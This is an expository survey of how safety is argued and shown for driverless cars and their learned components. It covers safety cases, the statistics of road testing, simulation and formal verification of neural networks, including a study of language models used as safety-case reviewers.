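UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case for the entire product. It does not tell the maker which technology to use or set a pass mark for road tests. It consists mainly of long lists of topics and known pitfalls in areas such as sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. The maker has to address each required topic or justify leaving it out, which helps guard against the most common weakness of a safety case, a hazard that nobody thought to include. The standard also calls for independent assessment, and for indicators that show whether particular claims in the case still hold once the vehicle is in service.

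Both documents work best when the maker knows exactly what is in the vehicle and what counts as a correct output. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that with foundation models the maker can't be certain of either. A supplier may update the model without giving the system's owner any say. When there is no agreed correct output to test against, developers often argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This argument is weaker than it looks because the old system was often never certified either.

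### Putting numbers on confidence

A regulator reading a long safety case wants to know how confident to be in its top goal. Some researchers ask experts how confident they are in each piece of evidence and combine the answers upwards through the diagram. They often use a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of one claim from the probabilities of the claims it depends on.

It is hard to calculate confidence in a top goal from confidence in the goals beneath it. Suppose a top goal rests on five lower goals, and experts are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence that all five hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%. If one mistake would make all five fail together, it is 95%, and if no two can fail together, it is 75%. Usually nobody knows which case applies. If the engineers then notice a sixth goal that they had taken for granted, and are 95% sure of that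 too, the figure under independence drops to 74%, even though making the assumption explicit has improved the safety case.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques in 2017. Supporters of a technique had usually offered one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway found other examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They advised against relying on the techniques to approve critical systems without further validation.

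A more modest calculation holds up better. Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) asked what follows if an assessor has doubt *x* that a system's probability of failure is below *y*. In the worst case, the system fails with probability *y* if the claim is true and fails for certain if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then at most

(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy

An assessor who is 99% sure that a brake fails less than once in 10,000 demands can guarantee only that it fails no more than about once in 100. Nearly all of that bound comes from the 1% doubt about the argument, because the calculation assumes that the brake always fails if the claim is false. That assumption is pessimistic, but the bound shows why it is hard to support a very low failure rate with an argument that leaves some doubt.

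### Arguments written to persuade

Hawkins and colleagues adopt a common definition of a safety case that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Critics worry about the word "compelling" because the people who write the case usually want the system approved, and a persuasive document can be wrong.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it had missed the danger. He found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the work as paperwork. They had left 40% of the hazards open and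 another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to change what their writers look for.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a related objection in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias, so the analysis should try to show that the system is unsafe. Her objection is more pressing for learned components, because a developer who can choose among many test sets, measures and thresholds has many chances to find a favourable one without meaning to.

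Supporters of assurance cases have mostly answered critics by making counter-arguments part of the method. GSN now has a notation for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of an argument. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to a claim, such as a track test in which the car did not brake for a wheelchair user. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between claim and evidence. For instance, if the test photographs came from the same streets as the training photographs, a high score on them is weak evidence of performance on other streets. Defeaters help only if someone raises the inconvenient ones, though, and whoever writes the case is badly placed to do that.

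Independent review deals with this more directly, but it takes a great deal of work. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. SMIRK's partners held formal inspections of the requirements, which added two that the first draft lacked, detecting pedestrians of any size and detecting pedestrians of any appearance. But the mismatch between 99% and 3% was still in the paper.

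Software can do part of the checking. It can reliably find a goal with no evidence under it or a circular argument, but it cannot determine whether the evidence supports the goal, which is where the Nimrod safety case went wrong.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could go further. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published cases, including one for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, and kept a fifth case as a worked example for the prompts. They converted the diagrams to structured text. Each model reviewed each case against the four criteria in the GSN standard:

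- whether a reader can follow the argument
- whether its structure is sound
- whether it is complete and unambiguous
- whether it survives attack

The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: a bare request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the instructions plus the worked example. They ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. After agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

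Adding instructions and an example to the bare request improved DeepSeek-R1's average across the three ratings from 2.92 to 1.95, where lower is better. GPT-4.1 was close behind at 2.19. The models were generally most useful for checking structure. DeepSeek-R1 found that the pump's case had nothing to support its claim about preventing overdoses, and GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in the same document. Every model also reported problems that didn't exist. Gemini reported that another claim in the pump's case lacked support, although the evidence was there, apparently because two claims had the same label.

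The models also scored the cases. Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but their individual scores agreed only about as often as expected by chance. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a statistic where 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance, so a regulator could not use such a score to accept or reject a case.

This study gives little evidence of how well the models find real flaws, because it had no list of known flaws to compare against and no human reviewer doing the same job. The ratings mainly measure how helpful a review looked to one expert. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far stronger, but a stronger model would still be limited if it saw only the text of the argument, as these did. The models did worst on completeness, partly because they flagged missing explanations that were in supporting documents they had not been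 given. A reviewer of SMIRK's case would likewise need the requirements, test results and data together to notice that the safety cage kept rejecting the construction worker.

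## How much testing would show that it is safe enough?

Much of a safety case exists because engineers cannot read a learned component the way they read code. For some kinds of failure, a maker can avoid this difficulty by testing the finished system for so long, with so few failures, that the record is enough evidence. Such testing usually takes too long for failures that kill people, as a short calculation shows.

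### The zero-failure bound

Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of r per mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, a tester must drive far enough that a car with a rate of r or worse would have had at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

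n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so the test must cover about three times the average distance between the failures it is meant to rule out. Statisticians use the same rule of three in clinical trials. If none of 300 patients has a serious reaction, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For a part that may fail at most once in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems, the same calculation gives 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing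 for a single copy.

The 95% means that a car worse than the bound would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. The calculation also assumes that the car, the roads and the weather stay the same.

### Why the obvious shortcuts fail

The difficulty of testing for very rare failures predates driverless cars. In the NASA study *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

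They then tried a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They fitted one to data from six programs. For five of them, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 150,000 and 680,000 years.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of shared failures were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. There is good reason to doubt that the failures would be independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were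 independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. If we know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t hours, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours beforehand.

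Prior knowledge could shorten the test, but it would have to be very strong. An engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, has to be nearly convinced of the million before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development method could justify such a belief. Even if a method has succeeded on ten products out of ten, an assessor who knows nothing else about it can give it only an 11/12 chance of succeeding on the next.

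One solution is to design the rest of the system so that no software needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free test demands would support that figure at 95% confidence, which is often feasible.

### Showing that a car is better than human drivers

The 275 million miles only show that a car is no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. A car that really was 20% safer would have just a 9% chance of getting through them without a death. A fairer test allows some deaths and compares the count with the human one. If h is the human death rate and a is the car's, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

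n = a · (z / (h − a))²

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a car that is 20% safer this comes to 5 billion miles. Over that distance one would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the car, and chance alone could easily move the second number by ten. Even then the test would miss the improvement half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are very expensive to show, and a 5% improvement needs 215 billion miles.

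Derek Jones objected on a safety engineers' mailing list to the assumption of a fleet of only a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked what could justify letting cars onto the roads in large numbers, whereas Jones's fleet would already be there. Regulators have the same problem with airliners. Most types have turned out to be very safe, but at certification it is hard to tell whether a new one will be among the few that kill many passengers before the designers fix the flaw. Strigini's reply answers Jones on approval, but Jones's arithmetic still holds for judging a fleet already in service.

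### What an update does to the evidence

A large fleet could cover 275 million miles, but probably not with one version of the software. At 2 million miles a week it would take more than two and a half years, and developers are very unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long. If they released a new version every six weeks, each would drive 12 million miles. Driving that far without a death would only support an upper bound of one death per 4 million miles, which is 23 times the human rate.

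*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the version of the software that the claim is about. Adding up miles across versions would be reasonable if every update were harmless, but retraining can change every weight in a network. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

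Developers can instead point to a trend, such as a fall in disengagements (occasions when a test car hands back control or its safety driver takes over). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against treating this as a measure of safety. As the car improves, safety drivers may pay less attention or trust it more, and so fail to intervene when they should. A good trend over many updates also does not show that the latest update, the one on the road, was an improvement.

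### Conservative Bayesian inference

Nobody should put a car on public roads without some reason to think it safe, but the zero-failure bound doesn't take that reason into account. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can, but it needs a probability for every possible failure rate. If engineers can justify only some of these probabilities and choose the rest for mathematical convenience, the result may be too optimistic without their noticing. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then use the probability distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

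Let θ be the confidence, before road testing, that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and let p be the rate to rule out. For a record without deaths, the worst case puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest at p or just above it, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles, the confidence that the rate is below p is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

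Zhao, Salako and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour. Reaching 95% confidence means raising them to 19 to 1, roughly double, which takes 69 million miles of testing instead of 275 million. If θ is 10%, the test has to raise the odds 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

The saving therefore depends on being 90% confident, before any testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a bold claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles of driving to support a bound of one death per 243 million miles, compared with 1.2 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all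 rates as equally likely.

Some evidence from testing one version can carry over to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further test miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the engineers held a strong belief about the old version's death rate but for the new version have only a comparison with the old one.

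Later work applies the method to other kinds of change and finds similar limits. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their worked example, engineers who are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as about 120 summer ones.

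*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. If the log shows that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, an assessor who tries to use the log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

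### Simulation and rare events

Simulation is a cheap way to accumulate test miles. By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with 20 million driven on real roads. But most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car on one journey in a million, and the car hits one in a hundred of these cyclists. A simulator that copies ordinary traffic would need 10 billion journeys to produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the collision rate to within about 20%.

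Importance sampling shortens the test by making the rare event common and then correcting for it. If the cyclist swerves on every simulated journey, 10,000 journeys produce about 100 collisions. The tester multiplies the collision fraction, one in a hundred, by the one-in-a-million chance of a swerve, and gets the same rate from a millionth of the runs. In general, if the tester draws N scenarios x₁ to x_N, the estimate is

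(1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability of the scenario in real traffic, and q is its probability in the test. Testers rarely know beforehand which scenarios to favour. In cross-entropy methods, they run a batch, shift q towards the runs that came closest to a crash, and repeat.

The estimate depends on p being accurate. If cyclists swerve ten times as often as the model assumes, the true collision rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and extra runs will not reveal the error. A scenario missing from the model, such as a person lying in the road, adds nothing to the estimate. The collision fraction can also be wrong if a detector responds differently to simulated cyclists and real ones. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods typically need a validated model.

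Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the field lacks rigorous methods for measuring how closely a simulator matches reality, or for converting a mismatch into a change in estimated risk. They propose a formal measure as a first step. They also warn that finding many failures in hand-picked scenarios may do little to improve safety. Some faults in large IBM systems would each have appeared about once in 5,000 years of use, so fixing many of them could matter less than fixing one that appears every five years.

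Developers can use simulation without a full model of traffic, as Waymo does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that take several weeks for each candidate version of the software. Most are simulations built from sensor data, some of it recorded on a test track, where engineers also check the simulated results. The engineers compare the car with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. They do not weight the scenarios by how often each occurs, so the tests can show that the car handles a sudden lane change well but cannot give a crash rate.

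Waymo also simulates what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 47 contacts with other road users or objects in 6.1 million miles, 29 of them only in simulation. The paper calls such simulations "informative, but not definitive", partly because the outcome depends on the model's predictions of how nearby people would react. The simulations also used the software of the time, because engineers had already used the same incidents to improve the newest version.

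### What testing can establish

Road testing provides useful evidence about frequent events much sooner than about deaths. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's distances and a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million miles (under a week) | 65 million miles (33 weeks) |
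| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million miles (2 weeks) | 161 million miles (81 weeks) |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million miles (137 weeks) | 11 billion miles (over 100 years) |

For crashes and injuries, the right-hand column is more realistic because even a very good car will have some, if only when other drivers run into it. Crash statistics such as Waymo's can therefore provide some evidence about injuries within a year or two, provided that updates do not change the car too much. If a car were far better than human drivers, the statistics would show it sooner.

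A learned system's crash rate may not predict its death rate. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death, but a learned system may have a different ratio. A car might avoid nearly all the low-speed bumps that make up most human crashes but very occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at full speed. Its crash record would look excellent for years. A regulator who has to decide during that time needs other evidence about the rare failures, such as a proof about the software or tests of a simple backup that can stop the car.

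## Can a learned component be proved correct?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs. A neural network whose weights no longer change is a fixed formula built from multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. A computer can therefore calculate limits on its output, even though nobody can read requirements off its weights.

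### The verification problem

Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and Y for the set of safe outputs. The question is whether

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

A verifier is software that either proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in X with an unsafe output) or runs out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

The answer is only as useful as the choice of the input set X and the set of allowed outputs Y. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance. X contains every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y contains every piece of advice except "clear of conflict". Image classifiers have no such physical inputs, so the usual property is local robustness. X contains every image that differs from a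 given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that still rank the same class first.

### Bounding and branching

A very small network shows how verifiers work. Most units in the networks they handle apply the function ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take two such units and one input:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because they combine values that never occur together. The first unit reaches 2 only when x is 2, and the second unit then outputs 1.

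Splitting on the sign of x − 1 removes the problem. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y equals x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 1, both units are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the true range is 0 to 1 and the requirement holds.

The second case works only because the verifier keeps the formula x − (x − 1). With plain intervals it would still get 0 to 2. Modern verifiers therefore carry linear formulas through the whole network. Where a unit's sign is uncertain, they trap its output between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never below z and never above (z + 1)/2. Substituting x − 1 for z gives

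x/2 ≤ y ≤ 1

which already establishes the range of 0 to 1 without a split. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the verifier tunes the slopes to tighten the result.

In a larger network the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, so the verifier has to branch as well. It first bounds the output over all of X. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the output is safe, it splits one uncertain unit, or the input range, into two cases and bounds each of them. It discards the cases it has proved safe and splits the rest again. A network with 300 units could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. In practice many units keep the same sign throughout a small X, so they don't need splitting, and one good bound can prove a huge number of cases safe at once.

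### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford made neural network verification practical in 2017 with a tool called Reluplex. It extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units, and it considered a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. The team also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

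Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. A network takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction to the other aircraft, and selects one of five turn advisories. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the same 186 questions. Three tools settled every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a specific input for which a network breaks a rule that engineers wrote for it.

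*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, the annual competition had eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

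The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Network | Size | Property | Time limit per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Advice obeys a rule across a range of encounters | 116 seconds | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same class after changes to some or all pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 proofs in 18 |
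| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 100 seconds | 123 proofs in 200 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the same object | 5 minutes on average | 66 proofs in 72 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same class after changes to every pixel | 8 minutes | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 |

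A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its verification queries let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units with a fixed sign. The transformers are much smaller than VGG-16 but still hard to verify, partly because they multiply computed values by each other as well as weighting and adding them. They also classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

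The properties are also modest. For example, a classifier may be proved robust to a change of 1/255 in each pixel, which is invisible. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when its camera moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Fog or a pedestrian in a dark coat changes an image far more.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One such network, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

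Verifiers have bugs too. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, lost points for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT, for instance, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at these questions, but it had ten penalties elsewhere. False proofs would also be harder to detect here, because the benchmark's designers had removed most questions with easy counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues also note that verifiers often reason about exact real numbers, while the network in the vehicle rounds its arithmetic, so the proof may describe a slightly different program.

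### Proofs about the whole control loop

A proof about a network covers one decision, but a crash usually follows from a sequence of them. Closed-loop verification covers the sequence, starting from a set of possible states, such as a car's positions and speeds. The verifier bounds the network's outputs over that set, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If no set overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the time steps calculated.

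Each calculated set is somewhat too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess can build up. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre either side of the lane centre, and its controller removes half the error at every step. The true range halves each time. A verifier that tracks only intervals calculates a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, adds it to a position between −1 and 1, and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because the intervals don't record that the correction always points towards the centre. After ten steps the car is within 1 millimetre of the centre, but the calculated range extends 58 metres to each side.

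Keeping the formula that links correction to position removes all the error in this example. But real networks and physics are nonlinear, so some error remains at each step and feeds into the next. Splitting the starting set into small pieces reduces this error, though the number of pieces multiplies with each added state variable.

Another approach is to prove a property of a single step that implies safety for all time. If every state in a safe set leads back into the set, a system that starts there can never leave. The requirement EB(S) ⊆ S for emergency braking has this form. Engineers can also look for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that falls at every step. This function can itself be a neural network, which a verifier checks together with the controller.

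The 2026 competition included 80 questions of this kind about a simulated drone with six state variables. Two tools settled them all, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs hold for that approximation, so someone still has to show how closely a real drone follows it.

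Engineers can also avoid proving anything about the network. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, describes software that runs while the vehicle is moving and calculates which states the learned controller's decisions could lead to. The software can then switch to a simpler controller, so the proof has to cover the switching rule and that controller.

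### Controllers that use a camera

A closed-loop proof requires a description of the inputs the network can receive in each state. For a camera, that description must cover every image the car might record when it is, for example, half a metre left of the lane centre. No simple range of pixel values describes this set, because most combinations of pixel values are noise.

Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the images from the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that stand for everything else that varies, such as lighting. They join this generator to the controller and verify the pair as one network with only a handful of inputs. One competition benchmark does this for an aircraft steering along a taxiway. The inputs are its distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The tools check whether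 the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, which a closed-loop analysis could then use in place of the network. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving the property in 59.

Another benchmark uses one network to generate a picture of a car ahead at a chosen distance and checks whether a second network estimates the same distance from the picture. The best tools found 12 counterexamples and 8 proofs in 21 cases. A counterexample is hard to interpret because either the first network generated the car at the wrong distance or the second estimated the distance wrongly.

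The method assumes that the generator can produce, for every state, every image that matters. If its training images contained no roadworks, its generated images will not contain them either, and the proof will not cover roadworks. The generator may miss rare images even if its samples look realistic. The assumption is easier to defend for a taxiway with fixed markings than for a town.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a different substitute for the camera and perception network, a table that gives the probability of each network output in each state of the system. A conventional analysis can then calculate the probability that the whole system fails. This allows for an imperfect network, but the probabilities must be accurate for the conditions in which the system is used. A simple table of this kind also treats errors at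 different moments as independent, so it would understate the danger from a detector that keeps missing the same person, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker because of its safety cage.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can divide the problem by giving each component an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, the contracts combine into a contract for the whole system. An emergency brake needs one contract for each step of its control loop. The first guarantees a distance estimate accurate to within a given error, the second guarantees full braking when that distance is too short, and the third guarantees a certain loss of speed.

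*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such contracts even when they rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove some contracts, test others in simulation and assume the rest, for example on a supplier's word. The tool then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its requirement.

Their first case is a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It takes the median of three distance readings, which come from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera system has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some error, the median must be too, whatever the camera reports, because two of the three readings lie within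 that margin. Such conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes, which the proof covers. The researchers used the whole simulation budget on the other 65%.

After eight hours, ScenicProver showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Testing the car as a whole for the same time gave a bound of only 91.55%, which ScenicProver passed within 15 minutes. For a drone that flies along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of scenes and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%, halving the maximum failure rate. This is about the expected gain, because proved scenes need no simulation and the same amount of simulation therefore covers about twice as many scenes.

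These bounds are far from what a brake needs. A figure of 94.59% leaves room for a failure in one scene out of 18. Part of the shortfall comes from the rule for combining contracts, which adds up the uncertainty in each one. The researchers assumed that the brakes work as specified 99% of the time, which alone lowers the bound by a full percentage point. More importantly, neither case has a neural network processing images. The simulated sensors, including the camera, take the true distance or position and add random errors. Vin and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality for later work. Their results are good evidence that contracts save testing effort, but they don't show that a real perception network can meet its contract.

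The braking proofs were written by hand, which took a long time, while Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. A proof checker checks both in the same way, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote them. If proofs become this quick to write, most of the remaining work will be justifying their assumptions.

### What the guarantees assume

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems. It extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them and labels each by subject. Safety was the most common guarantee. The survey treats a proof as a statement about a model, and as applying to the real system only when the assumptions linking the two are true.

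Those links were weakest around the learned parts. About 54% of the labels on assumptions concerned modelling, such as how the analysis simplifies the system, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, though many of the systems used them. Many safety guarantees also held only if the system started in particular states.

Li and colleagues labelled the papers by hand, and their broad category for simplifying the system may include some assumptions about sensors. Authors may also omit assumptions because of page limits, and the sample probably contains too few papers on perception. Even so, anyone using one of these guarantees in a safety case will often have to work out what it requires of the camera.

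One of the papers proves a controller safe provided that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. SMIRK's limit on repeated misses in five images has the same form, so engineers could test a detector against such an assumption directly.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

The main objection to formal verification is that it works only for requirements that can be stated exactly, which excludes recognising a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues argue more generally that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of those inputs exists. Researchers instead use small regions around the training images. A robustness proof then shows that the network's answer is stable near a known photograph, but not that it is right for a pedestrian unlike any in the photographs. *The CAISAR Platform*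 (2025) argues that the field still focuses on such robustness properties.

Better languages for writing properties are part of the answer for people who already know what they want to prove. In the format that most verifiers have used, one line of mathematics about robustness can take a couple of thousand lines to write, and a property cannot refer to two networks at once. A version released in 2026 can handle several networks and nonlinear formulas. CAISAR and a similar language, Vehicle, let engineers write a property once and apply it to a whole data set.

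Many requirements exist in words but not yet in formal terms, a shortage that Zheng and colleagues call the "specification bottleneck". They propose having foundation models draft requirements, partly to ease this shortage, but a draft may differ subtly from the intended requirement. Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026) warn in *claimcheck* that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested is worthless but still passes every check. They have assembled 3,234 pairs of plain-language requirements and formal versions to measure how well such mismatches can be detected. Their work concerns ordinary software and mathematical theorems, where a correct formal version usually exists, whereas a concept such as "pedestrian" may not have one.

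A more convincing reply is to state the requirement for the whole vehicle. "The car does not hit the car ahead" is easy to write in terms of positions and speeds, and a contract can then require the perception system only to report the distance within an error margin. Testers still have to show that the perception system stays within that margin.

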